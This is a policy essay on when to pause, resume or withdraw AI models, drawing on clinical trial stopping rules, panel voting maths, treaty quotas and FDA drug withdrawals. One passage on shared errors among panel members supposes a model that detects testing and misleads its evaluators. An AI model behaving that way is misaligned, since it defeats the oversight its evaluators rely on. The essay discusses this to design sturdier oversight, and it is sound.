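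AI has both kinds of uncertainty. A laboratory can test whether a model is able to write working attack code without releasing it, but will find it harder to learn in advance what a few million strangers will try to do with it. A small release can serve as the exploratory well for questions like this. With p = 0.8% again, if a company gives a hosted model to 1% of its users for a tenth of the period and then knows the answer, the expected loss is about 0.11, compared with 0.79 for a full release now and 0.99 for withholding the model throughout.

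That calculation assumes that 1% of the users can do only 1% of the harm. This is false if one of those users is a capable attacker, so who gets early access matters as much as how many people get it. The calculation also assumes that the company can withdraw the model, so it doesn't support releasing weights on a small scale.

### How clinical trials decide when to stop

Medical researchers have long had to decide in advance how much evidence should end a trial. Many trials have a data monitoring committee, which *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, describes as a group of experts who review the results as they accumulate. The committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, and should be independent of the company that pays for it. Its members are often the only people who can compare treatment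 and placebo results while the trial is running. *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, reports that the regulator emphasizes that the threshold for stopping a trial is usually lower for harm than for benefit.

A large American trial of hormone treatment used such thresholds. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Writing Group for the Women's Health Initiative Investigators, 2002) reports on 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who were randomly assigned to take two hormones or a placebo. The researchers hoped that the hormones would prevent heart disease and feared that they would cause breast cancer. They set a one-sided significance level of 2.5% for stopping because of benefit and 5% for stopping because of harm. If the hormones made no difference, they were therefore willing to accept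 up to a 5% chance of wrongly finding harm, the more cautious error, but only a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding benefit.

The monitoring board looked at the data every six months. By late 1999 it had noticed small but consistent signs of harm to the heart and blood vessels, but none had crossed a boundary. The trial continued, and participants received warnings in 2000 and 2001. On 31 May 2002, at the tenth analysis, the z-score for breast cancer was −3.19, well past its boundary of −2.32. (A z-score measures how far a result is from "no difference" in units of its expected random variation.) A combined index of risks and benefits also indicated harm, and the board recommended stopping after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5. For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, there were eight extra cases of invasive breast cancer.

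The extra caution applied more narrowly than the two headline levels suggest. Only breast cancer was tested at the full 5% level. The plan corrected the levels for the seven other outcomes, including heart disease and stroke, because checking many outcomes produces more false alarms. Dividing 5% by seven leaves about 0.7% for each, which is stricter than the 2.5% for benefit. This helps to explain why the cardiovascular signs could persist for more than two years without ending the trial. An AI developer that monitors dozens of possible harms will face the same problem. A correction avoids near-constant false alarms, but it also means that a real danger nobody singled out beforehand has to be very obvious before it counts.

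Some trials require equally strong evidence to stop for harm and to stop for benefit. *The World Health Organization ACTION-I Trial*, which tests steroid treatment before birth for babies likely to arrive early, uses a level of 0.1% in both directions. The outcome is the death of a baby, and a death the treatment causes is as bad as one it would have prevented. In the terms used above, H and B are about equal, so there is no reason to require less evidence in one direction.

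The hormone trial also shows both sides of the argument about lost evidence. The board stopped only the combined treatment, and a parallel trial of oestrogen alone continued because its balance of risks and benefits was still uncertain. Researchers could therefore keep collecting evidence on that question. But the decision also affected studies that the board did not control. *Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment* describes an Estonian hormone trial that had finished recruiting 1,823 women half a year before the American announcement. The announcement greatly influenced the Estonian trial, both directly and through its effect on another trial, WISDOM. A well-publicised AI withdrawal could likewise end useful testing at other companies.

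### When nobody agrees on p or H

The hormone researchers could count cancers. For advanced AI much of H comes from events that have never happened, and people who work on the subject disagree widely about how likely and how bad those events are. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey distrusted estimates of this kind, and the formulas are very sensitive to them. Here are the thresholds with B = 1 and W = R = 0.5 for three values of H:

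| Harm H | Stop above | Resume below |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 13.8% | 4.6% |
| 99 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 990 | 0.15% | 0.05% |

If everyone agrees that p is 1%, the company should restart a paused model under the smallest H, leave the model as it is under the middle one, and withdraw a model already in use under the largest. Disagreement about p matters just as much, because when p is small the decision depends mainly on p multiplied by H. Being wrong about either by a factor of ten will often lead to the wrong choice.

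The dispute over Fable 5 looks like a disagreement about H, since Anthropic counted only what the jailbreak had unlocked and the government counted everything the model could do without its safeguards. Repeating Amazon's test would not have narrowed that disagreement.

The ratio of the stopping threshold to the resuming threshold, however, does not depend on H. It is (B + W) / (B − R), which is three in every row of the table. A company can estimate the value of the service and the cost of switching it off and on from its revenue, its customers and its engineers' time. So people who disagree about H by a factor of a hundred could still agree on the ratio and argue only about where to put the two thresholds. The ratio does grow when an answer is expected, as Dixit's result implies.

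Another way around the problem is to set tolerable error rates, as clinical trials do, and leave H out of the rule. A developer could promise that its tests will miss no more than 5% of the dangerous models that researchers deliberately build to check those tests. This is easier to verify than a probability of catastrophe. But whoever chooses 5% over 1% still has to make a judgement about H, because the choice depends on how bad a missed danger would be.

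It also matters whose harm the formula counts. A company that expects to bear only a tenth of the damage will use H = 9.9 when the true figure is 99. Even if its engineers are honest about p, it will keep the model running until p reaches 13.8%, when it should have stopped at 1.5%. If outsiders set H in advance and the company's tests supply only p, the company can no longer make this mistake, though it will still have a reason to prefer a low p.

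## How many votes a reversal should need

The previous formulas assume one decider with one estimate of the danger, but members of a panel usually disagree.

### A panel of nine

Suppose nine people vote on whether to lift a pause. Each has a 0.7 probability of judging correctly whether the model is safe, independently of the others, and votes accordingly. The chance that exactly k are right is C(9, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ, where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from nine. Adding this up for k from five to nine gives the chance that a simple majority lifts a mistaken pause. For a justified pause, 0.7 and 0.3 are swapped, because people vote to lift it only when they are wrong.

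| Votes needed to lift | Chance of lifting a mistaken pause | Chance of lifting a justified pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 96% |
| 5 | 90% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 73% | 2.5% |
| 7 | 46% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 4% | 0.002% |

Raising the quota from five votes to seven almost eliminates the risk of lifting a justified pause, but it leaves more than half of mistaken pauses in place. The same tradeoff applies to withdrawals. If withdrawing a model takes seven votes, the panel removes a dangerous one only 46% of the time. Lowering the quota to three raises that to 99.6%, but the panel then also removes a safe model 54% of the time.

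The best quota depends on how probable danger was before the panel voted. Each vote to lift the pause multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 7/3, and each vote against divides them by the same amount. A vote of five to four therefore multiplies the odds by 2.3, six to three by 12.7, and seven to two by 69. In the earlier example, the decider should resume only if the probability of danger is below 0.5%. If that probability was 5% before the vote, a vote of six to three lowers it to 0.4%, which is enough, but five to four lowers it only to 2.2%. If it was 20%, the panel needs seven votes. A quota of seven therefore suits a pause based on serious suspicion but is too strict for one based on slight suspicion.

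The members' accuracy also matters. If each is right only 60% of the time, a seven-to-two vote multiplies the odds by 7.6, which is weaker evidence than a six-to-three vote from the original panel. A company might gain more by giving its panel better information than by raising the quota.

### Voting again

A pause ends as soon as one vote to lift it passes, but after a failed vote somebody can call another. If the panel holds four independent votes with a quota of seven, it lifts a mistaken pause about 92% of the time and a justified one 1.7% of the time. Both figures are better than those for a single vote by simple majority. But four votes by simple majority would lift a justified pause 34% of the time, and even with a quota of seven, monthly votes for a year would lift one 5% of the time. Limits on repeat votes therefore matter as much as the quota, and a rule that sets only the quota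 doesn't determine how hard the pause is to lift.

These figures assume that each vote is a fresh judgement, which requires new evidence or new members. If the same nine people reread the same report, their second vote will mostly repeat their first. The main change between such votes is that losses from the pause grow, which pushes members only towards lifting it. It makes sense to allow another vote only when there is new evidence.

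Another possibility is to require a simple majority in two consecutive votes, with new tests in between. If the votes are independent, this lifts 81% of mistaken pauses and 1% of justified ones. A single vote with a quota of seven lifts far fewer mistaken pauses and keeps only slightly more justified ones. The drawback of two votes is a delay before any pause can end.

### When members share the same errors

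Members of a safety panel will often rely on the same test results. In the extreme case, all nine members follow a single test that is right 70% of the time. They then always vote together, so the panel lifts a justified pause 30% of the time whether a reversal needs five votes or nine.

If the members instead rely on the shared test in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half, a simple majority lifts a justified pause 20% of the time. Raising the quota to seven reduces this only to 15%, whereas with fully independent members the same change reduced it from 9.9% to 0.4%. The higher quota still makes a mistaken pause much harder to lift, reducing the chance from 80% to 58%.

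A model that can detect when it is being tested could cause this kind of shared error, because it would mislead everyone who relies on the test. Adding people who read the same report wouldn't help much. Giving some members their own testers, or access to evidence from actual use that the others have not seen, would be better.

### When one actor is enough

With a quota of one, the panel would lift a justified pause 96% of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg study this situation, in which any of several actors can take a step alone, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They assume that every actor wants what is best for everyone but misjudges the step's value by a random amount. If each acts on its own estimate, someone still takes harmful steps too often, because the most optimistic actor decides.

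Let V be the true value of the step, negative if the step is harmful, and let F be the cumulative distribution of the errors. One actor wrongly goes ahead with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N actors does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If the errors follow a normal distribution and V is one standard deviation below zero, a lone actor goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50% with four actors and 79% with nine. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so earlier but hadn't.

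The actors could be AI companies with similar models. If three of them hold their models back and the fourth releases its own, the public is exposed, however strict the other three companies' voting rules are. The same applies to everyone who could publish a copy of a model's weights.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The actors can share what they know, or each can demand a wider margin before acting alone. In one version of their model, the best margin is 0.54 standard deviations for two actors and 1 for four. The actors can also hold a majority vote and abide by it. In a simulation with five actors, voting came close to the best achievable result, because the outcome depends on the middle estimate instead of the highest. Voting also reduces bias if the voters' biases are at least partly independent.

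The main objection is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have improved history overall. The online reply *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up this concession. The objection's strength depends on whether the step can be undone. Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem with acting alone is milder for reversible steps, so it is a stronger argument against letting one person publish weights than against letting one person switch a hosted model back on.

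The opposite problem arises when any one actor can block a step. The most pessimistic actor then decides, and good steps happen too rarely. On the panel of nine, giving every member a veto over lifting a pause leaves 96% of mistaken pauses in place. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

A company that lets any engineer take a model offline creates the same problem. If 200 engineers each have an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that a safe model is dangerous, the chance that at least one of them stops it is 87%. This rule may be acceptable if the danger is sudden and a majority has to confirm the stop within a day or two, but it would be a poor rule if the stop lasted until all 200 agreed to end it.

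### When a group can wait and learn

The voters considered so far want the same thing and disagree only about the facts. Voters' interests can also differ, for example when governments or customers have seats on the panel.

Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, model a group that can start an irreversible project now or vote on it again later. In each period, the project gives a payoff of 1 − c to every voter who gains from it and −c to every other voter. At the first vote, voters know whether they would gain in the first period. Each has an even chance of gaining in the second period and finds out just before the second vote.

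Suppose the group is large and c is 0.2, so the project is good on average. If the project is adopted now, a voter it hurts today loses 0.2 and can expect to gain 0.3 later, for a total of 0.1. But under simple majority, a project rejected now has about an even chance of passing later, so waiting is worth about 0.15 and this voter rejects a good project. If the quota is two thirds, a large group that is split roughly evenly will almost never adopt the project later, so waiting is worth almost nothing and the same voter supports the project now.

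When c is 0.8, the project is bad on average, but under simple majority those who gain today still vote for it, because rejecting it would forgo today's gain and it may well pass later anyway. A higher quota removes this motive too.

If all values of c are equally likely, the best quota is between 7/11 (about 64%) and two thirds, which means six votes out of nine. Simple majority is the worst quota, worse even than unanimity, so setting the quota too high does less harm than setting it too low. When Messner and Polborn let the group repeal the project, the best quota stayed between 64% and 75%, and repeal needed the same supermajority. They offer the model as one explanation for why most countries require a supermajority to change their constitutions.

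This is weak support for making an AI release hard to withdraw, because the voters in Messner and Polborn's model learn what suits them, whereas a safety panel learns whether an AI system is dangerous. Their argument applies better to governments dividing the benefits and burdens of AI than to nine engineers assessing a test result. They also find that the best quota gets closer to a simple majority as voters' interests become more stable.

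Messner and Polborn would ideally set a low quota for the first vote and a higher one for the second. They doubt that most groups could apply such a rule, because people would argue about whether a proposal was really new. Limits on repeat votes have the same problem. A company could slightly retrain a refused model and present it as a new one, so the rule would have to specify how much must change before the panel votes again.

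In that model the voters learn by waiting, but *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici 2010) considers groups that learn only by trying something. Suppose several hospitals must jointly decide whether to keep using a new AI system. Over time some discover that it works well for them, while the rest remain unsure. An unsure hospital faces two risks. A majority of winners may force it to continue even if it turns out to lose from the system, which Strulovici calls the "loser trap". Or it may learn that it benefits, only for an unsure majority to abandon the system ("winner frustration"). Both risks make voters less willing to experiment, so in the basic model a simple majority stops too early.

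Strulovici shows that no fixed quota is always best, since for any two quotas, each works better than the other in some circumstances. Raising the quota for continuing over time can produce the best outcome, because a good project should have more known winners the longer it runs.

A rising quota suits cases where any news that arrives is likely to be good, so silence is discouraging. News about a released model's safety is mostly bad, since it comes from incidents, and a long quiet period is mildly reassuring. If the number of votes needed to keep the model in use rose during that period, continued use would become harder to approve as the evidence for its safety improved. Strulovici also finds that when news is bad, groups can experiment for too long as well as too briefly.

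The laboratory study *Collective experimentation* tested a simple version of the theory. The theory predicted that groups would do best if nobody could vote in the middle of an experiment, but groups using simple majority did better. This result is a reason not to design an elaborate voting schedule around these models.

### Unequal quotas in practice

Several international bodies have rules that make one decision much harder to undo than another. Two of them protect a ban, one protects permission to mine, and one makes sanctions easy to restore.

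| Decision | What it takes to undo it | Error the rule guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on commercial whaling (1982) | Three quarters of the votes cast | Missed danger: hunting a species towards extinction |
| Ban on mining in Antarctica (1991) | Unanimity, with another route from 2048 | Missed danger: lasting damage to the environment |
| A seabed mining plan that experts recommend | Two thirds of the votes cast, plus a majority in each chamber | False alarm: a political majority rejecting a sound plan |
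| Relief from UN sanctions on Iran (2015) | One complaint, unless the Security Council votes to keep the relief | Missed danger: an ally's veto protecting a violation |

The International Whaling Commission, a body of governments, voted 25 to 7 for a moratorium that set commercial catch limits at zero. Adopting the moratorium required three quarters of the votes, and lifting it requires the same share. This equal threshold has entrenched the ban. In 2006 a resolution declaring the moratorium no longer necessary passed by 33 to 32, but the moratorium stayed in force because the vote fell short of three quarters.

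Countries that wanted to hunt found ways to do so without overturning the moratorium. A member that objects in time is not bound by it, and Norway hunts under its objection. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation about the moratorium. Japan hunted for years under permits for scientific research, lost a vote on resuming commercial whaling in 2018, and left the following year. The moratorium has been of some use, since worldwide catches are far below their earlier level, but the three-quarters rule has had the least effect on the countries most determined to hunt.

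A protocol to the Antarctic Treaty bans all mining except scientific research. Until 2048, only unanimous agreement among the treaty's voting members can change this. After that, any one of them can call a review conference, where a majority can adopt an amendment if that majority includes three quarters of the states that had a vote in 1991. The amendment takes effect only after three quarters of the current voting members ratify it, including all of the 1991 group, so any state in that group can still block it. The ban also stays until binding rules on mining are in force.

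Any party can leave the protocol with two years' notice if the conference adopts an amendment that has not taken effect within three years. No party can use this route yet. Critics have accused Russia of prospecting for oil and gas under the exception for research, but Russia describes the work as science.

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining beneath international waters. Its council must approve any plan that its expert commission recommends, unless "a two-thirds majority of its members present and voting" rejects it (ChanRobles Virtual Law Library). Rejection also needs a majority in each of the council's chambers, which are groups of states with similar interests. Three chambers have only four members, so two states in one of them can block a rejection. The rule comes from a 1994 agreement whose preamble mentions the spread of "market-oriented approaches" (EUR-Lex).

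If rejecting a plan took six votes of nine, the earlier panel would approve 27% of dangerous plans and reject only 2.5% of safe ones. That could be reasonable if the experts had already removed most of the dangerous plans. The six-vote rule also encourages opponents to act before there is a plan to vote on. More than 40 governments have taken positions against mining in international waters, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. The authority has still not finished the rules for commercial mining, and its council delayed them again in July, as Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports.

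The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm, has also gone around the council by applying for permission to mine from the United States, which does not belong to the authority. Observers saw this as an attempt to sidestep the authority, according to TerraDaily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*. The authority then asked its technical committee to investigate possible breaches of contract, and a subsidiary of the firm sued to protect its exploration rights. The company expects an American decision by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

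**Iran.** In 2015 the Security Council lifted sanctions on Iran as part of a deal limiting its nuclear programme. Restoring them would ordinarily have taken nine of fifteen votes and no veto, so Russia or China could have prevented it. *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) explains how the council reversed this. Any country in the deal could report that it believed Iran was seriously breaking its commitments. The council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it failed to do so, even because of a single veto, the sanctions returned automatically, which diplomats called "snapback". Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

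France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the procedure in 2025. The resolution to keep sanctions relief for Iran received four votes in favor, nine against and two abstentions, so it would have failed even without a veto (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month extension and lost by the same margin (Stimson, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects China-Russia resolution extending Iran nuclear sanctions relief*).

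The trigger has the same weakness as the mirror case, because the most suspicious country can start the process. The British representative told the council that the resolution required only a notification from one participant. This rule protects well against a missed danger, but a false accusation could also restore the sanctions unless the council passed a new resolution to stop it, with nine votes in favor and no veto from a permanent member.

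Russia and China then used rules that snapback had not changed to resist the result. They maintain that the sanctions have ended, and Russia says the 2015 resolution expired on 18 October 2025, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The returning sanctions were supposed to bring back a panel of experts to monitor violations. Appointing the experts required consensus, so for a year the council had none. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although eleven members voted for it, according to Nichols (2026) in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. If a company had to agree to every inspector, it could likewise block the monitoring of an AI pause that returned automatically.

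## Taking back a release: what drug withdrawals show

The United States has separate rules for approving a medicine and for withdrawing it. The maker bears the burden of proof in both cases. Even so, drugs that have failed their tests often stay on sale for years, mostly because sales continue by default until the regulator finishes its work.

### How a drug gets on and off the market

Before selling a new drug, its maker must give the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective, and inconclusive evidence counts against the maker. Federal law requires the agency to refuse the application if tests show that the drug is unsafe, if they fail to show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. The agency must also refuse if there is no "substantial evidence" that the drug is effective, which normally means evidence from well-controlled clinical trials.

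To withdraw an approval, the FDA must notify the maker, state its grounds and offer a hearing. One ground is that experience or tests show that the drug is unsafe. Another is that new evidence, read together with the old, shows that the drug "is not shown to be safe". A third is that new information leaves the drug without substantial evidence that it works. Under the second ground, the FDA only has to produce new evidence and show that the maker's original case no longer holds up. It doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous. The agency's hearing rules put the burden of proof on whoever contends that the drug is safe or effective.

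No one may sell a drug until the FDA approves it, but once it is approved, the maker can usually keep selling it until a withdrawal is complete. A delay in approval therefore costs the maker money, while a delay in withdrawal lets it keep earning money from the drug.

Under the statute, the health secretary must reinstate a drug's approval if the facts require it, but there is no deadline. The applicant can appeal a refusal or a withdrawal, but people an approved drug might harm have no matching right. Appeals open only to "affected customers" would create the same bias for AI.

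### The emergency power

In an emergency, the health secretary can suspend an approval immediately and offer the hearing afterwards if the secretary finds an "imminent hazard to the public health". FDA officials handle ordinary withdrawals, but Congress barred the secretary from delegating emergency suspensions to them.

A secretary first used the power in 1977, against phenformin, a diabetes pill that could cause an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood. The FDA's advisers had unanimously recommended removing it in October 1976. A consumer group petitioned for a suspension the following April, and the secretary ordered one in July, giving doctors and patients 90 days to change treatments. Seven doctors and six patients sued, arguing among other things that a hazard the government had known about for so long could not be imminent.

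Judge Corcoran disagreed in *Memorandum and Order*. He held that serious harm is "imminent" if it is likely during the time an ordinary withdrawal would take, even if there is no crisis. The FDA estimated that phenformin would kill between 4 and 60 patients a month and that the ordinary process would last another six to twelve months. In that time, between 10 and 700 people could die.

On this definition, the case for an emergency stop is stronger when the ordinary procedure is slower. If the FDA could have finished an ordinary withdrawal in a month, at most about 60 lives would have been at stake, and there would have been less reason to postpone the hearing. An AI developer with a slow procedure for withdrawing models should likewise expect its staff to use the emergency power more often.

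The secretary also weighed the harm that patients might suffer if the drug disappeared abruptly, given the alternatives, and how likely the ordinary process was to end in withdrawal anyway. Both factors would suit an AI rule. An emergency stop is much harder to justify if a full review will probably clear the product.

Phenformin also became a benchmark when a later secretary, Margaret Heckler, declined to suspend the painkiller phenylbutazone. According to the Pink Sheet's *PHENYLBUTAZONEOXYPHENBUTAZONE LABELING REVISIONS REQUESTED BY HECKLER*, she compared deaths from two blood disorders with the phenformin figures and found them in the range that the earlier decision had treated as acceptable. A benchmark like this makes decisions more consistent, but the first case may have been far worse than a suspension requires.

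The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025) notes that suspensions have remained rare. In February 2026 a federal court asked what else the government could do quickly if it found a problem with a drug. FDA's *Federal Defendants' Supplemental Brief* (2026) says there are no other "interim orders". The agency can force a change to a drug's label, but if the maker resists, reaching an order can take 75 days. New restrictions on prescribing or dispensing can take the maker 120 days to propose and the agency another 180 to approve, although the agency can move faster. For these reasons, the FDA often asks manufacturers to act voluntarily. In April 2020, for example, it asked every manufacturer of the heartburn drug ranitidine to withdraw it.

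A company is more likely to agree to a request if it knows what will follow a refusal. On 22 August 2025 the FDA suspended the licence of Ixchiq, a vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya. The day before, the manufacturer had given no sign that it would stop distribution voluntarily. Vaccines come under a different statute with looser rules, so the head of the FDA's vaccine centre could decide without the health secretary. He needed only a reasonable belief that there were grounds to revoke the licence. Like the order against Claude Fable 5, the suspension had no end date. Morgan Lewis point out that the threat of sudden suspension gives the agency a lot of leverage in negotiations.

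### Approval on early evidence

Patients with a serious illness may not have time to wait for full trials, so the FDA can grant "accelerated approval" under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*. This approval is based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The maker normally has to run a confirming trial afterwards to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

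If the confirming trial fails, or the maker doesn't pursue it diligently, the FDA "may" withdraw the approval through a quicker procedure. The statute uses "shall" for an ordinary approval that the evidence no longer supports. Congress thus made the approvals with the weakest evidence easier to withdraw, but didn't require the agency to withdraw them.

Accelerated approval is the closest thing in drug law to a provisional AI release. In draft guidance, the FDA adds that it should not consider accelerated approval if a proper confirming trial would be infeasible. AI developers could adopt this condition directly.

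### Makena and Avastin

Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously had a premature baby. The FDA gave it accelerated approval on 3 February 2011 because a trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks. That trial was not designed to test whether the babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second trial.

The second trial's results came out in October 2019. The trial had enrolled more than 1,700 women, nearly four times as many as the first, and found no improvement in the babies' health and no reduction in premature births. By then Makena had brought in more than $1 billion in sales, according to *Makena Withdrawal* (Brennan, 2019). An advisory committee recommended withdrawal that month, but the withdrawal took another three and a half years.

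*Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) shows where most of that time went. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena on 5 October 2020, and the company asked for a hearing nine days later. The FDA took ten months to grant the hearing and another fourteen to prepare for it. The hearing lasted three days. The final order came on 6 April 2023. AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* calculates that the agency reviewed Makena for 207 days before approving it and took more than four times as long to withdraw it.

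The committee at the hearing voted 15–0 that the second trial of Makena had not confirmed any benefit to babies, and the company agreed. Members also voted 13–1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that the drug prevented premature births, and 14–1 against leaving it on the market during another trial.

Several members stressed that nobody had proved Makena useless. One, Dr. Ellenberg, said they were "back to square zero", where they had been before anyone studied the drug. The member who abstained did so because the evidence did not show that Makena was ineffective either. The FDA would probably have lost if it had been required to prove that Makena did not work, but the burden was on the maker to show that it did, so uncertainty was enough for withdrawal.

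The company's arguments are ones an AI developer might make about a model that failed a test. It said the second trial enrolled lower-risk women, mostly outside the United States. It found an apparent benefit in a subgroup of 87 women, using a measure it devised after the trial, and asked for a narrower approval while it studied that group further. It also cited two other drugs that the FDA had left on the market after failed trials, which shows how any exception the agency makes can become an argument for another.

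The company also argued that a new trial would be easier to run if Makena stayed on sale. The patient representative disagreed, saying she would get the drug outside a trial if she could. Others pointed out that most drugs in trials are not yet for sale. One member worried that a withdrawal would scare women away from a trial. Still, a developer that wants to keep a failed product on the market to study it should generally have to explain why it can't study the product in a smaller group.

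The FDA withdrew its approval of the cancer drug Avastin for breast cancer more quickly. It had granted accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in February 2008 because the drug delayed tumour growth. Later trials found a smaller delay and no gain in survival, and the side effects included severe bleeding and heart problems. Advisers voted 12–1 against the breast cancer use in July 2010, and the FDA proposed withdrawing it that December. The maker, Genentech, opposed the proposal at a public hearing in June 2011, and the commissioner revoked the approval that November. Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer.

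That may be why counts of forced withdrawals differ. Fortune (2023) reported that Makena was the first drug with an accelerated approval that the FDA had formally forced off the market, and that all earlier withdrawals had been voluntary. *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024) counts Avastin as the first, Makena as the second and the cancer drug Pepaxto as the third.

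| Drug | Approved | Withdrawal proposed | Final order | Proposal to order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin (breast cancer only) | February 2008 | December 2010 | November 2011 | 11 months |
| Makena | February 2011 | October 2020 | April 2023 | 30 months |
| Pepaxto | February 2021 | July 2023 | February 2024 | 7 months |

### What the 2022 reform changed

Congress rewrote the rules in December 2022, too late for Makena, because the new procedure did not apply to withdrawals already in progress.

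The more important changes come before approval. The FDA must now set the conditions of any confirming trial by the day it approves the drug. These can include the trial's design, enrolment targets and a completion date. If the FDA decides that no trial is necessary, it must publish its reasons. It can also require the trial to be under way before approval. A company is much more likely to finish a trial that has already enrolled patients than one it has only promised to start.

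The reform also replaced the public hearing, and the maker now gets notice, an explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy, and a written appeal to someone who had no part in proposing the withdrawal. The public can comment. An advisory committee has to meet only if the maker asks for one and none has already advised on the withdrawal. But the statute sets no deadline for any of these steps, so the agency could still take two and a half years.

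The FDA took seven months to withdraw its approval of Pepaxto, the first drug to go through the new procedure. The confirmatory trial had failed, and patients taking Pepaxto appeared to die sooner. Its maker, Oncopeptides, argued that the drug might give patients two more months before their cancer progressed, but the FDA found that the shorter survival undermined this possible benefit (Troutman Pepper, 2024). The Pink Sheet's *Oncopeptides’ Pepaxto Withdrawal Speeds Through In 7 Months Under Expedited Procedures* suggests that the reform helped. It probably did, but Oncopeptides had stopped selling Pepaxto in the United States in 2021 and had much less to lose than the maker of Makena. A better test would be a drug that is still earning a lot of money. When the FDA suspended Ixchiq, it said it intended to use the new procedure to withdraw the vaccine's approval as well.

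### How long failed drugs stay on sale

Makena was an unusually slow case, but long delays are common. Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim (2021), in *Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials*, searched FDA records for every cancer drug with an accelerated approval up to the end of 2020. They found 18 approved uses, involving ten drugs, where the confirming trial had failed on its main measure or the maker had never completed it.

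By July 2021 the makers had voluntarily withdrawn eleven of the 18. The FDA had revoked one, Avastin for breast cancer. The other six were still approved. Among the withdrawn uses, the median time from the announcement of the bad result to withdrawal was 1.6 years, and the longest was 3.75 years. (These figures leave out one lung cancer drug, which the FDA restricted within six months but whose maker took eight more years to withdraw that use formally.)

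Two of the six remaining uses had moved up to regular approval. One was Avastin for a type of brain tumour. It did not improve survival, the trial's main measure, but the FDA accepted a delay in the tumour's growth instead. For the other, a melanoma treatment, the agency accepted positive results from different trials. These decisions may have been medically reasonable, but they show that naming a test in advance has little effect if the regulator can accept another one after seeing the results.

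Six of the eleven voluntary withdrawals came in 2021. In April of that year the FDA held a three-day public meeting on six uses whose trials had failed. Its advisers voted to withdraw two and to keep four until further trials finished. The makers withdrew those two in July. Eighteen cases are too few to prove much, but makers seem to respond more to a scheduled public review than to the failed trial itself.

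Even a withdrawal doesn't necessarily stop people using the drug. In 2021, the main American guidelines for cancer doctors still recommended Avastin for breast cancer, ten years after the FDA revoked its approval for that use.

The sample covers only clear failures, because Gyawali and colleagues excluded drugs that improved an early sign of benefit in the confirming trial but did not extend survival. A later study, *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed all 46 cancer uses that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 19 (41%) had not improved survival or quality of life in confirming trials, and another seven (15%) had no results yet. Of the uses that had moved up to regular approval, 60% had done so on surrogate measures, the same kind of evidence that had earlier supported only provisional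 approval.

Many patients take these drugs in the meantime. RAPS's *Study*, a news report on a research letter in *JAMA Oncology*, covers patients with one of five types of cancer for which the FDA had approved drugs on early evidence. Instead of standard treatment, more than a quarter of these patients received one of three drugs whose approval for that cancer later ended after a failed trial.

The FDA acts much faster to remove a dangerous drug than an ineffective one. DePeau-Wilson, in *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs*, compares two decongestants. In 2000 researchers linked phenylpropanolamine to strokes in women, and the FDA quickly acted to remove it. Phenylephrine, which replaced other decongestants in many cold medicines, was safe but seems not to work when swallowed. Two pharmacists petitioned the FDA about it in 2007, but the agency did not propose removing it until November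 2024. Acting faster on a drug linked to strokes than on an ineffective one is consistent with the cost formulas, but they would not justify a seventeen-year delay.

### Drugs that came back

Some withdrawals go too far, and in several cases the drug has returned for fewer patients. Lotronex, a treatment for irritable bowel syndrome, went on sale in early 2000. The maker withdrew it that November after reports of severe constipation and bowel damage, including several deaths. Patients who had found nothing else that worked campaigned for its return. In June 2002 the FDA allowed it back, but only for women with severe symptoms, at a lower starting dose and prescribed by doctors enrolled in a special programme.

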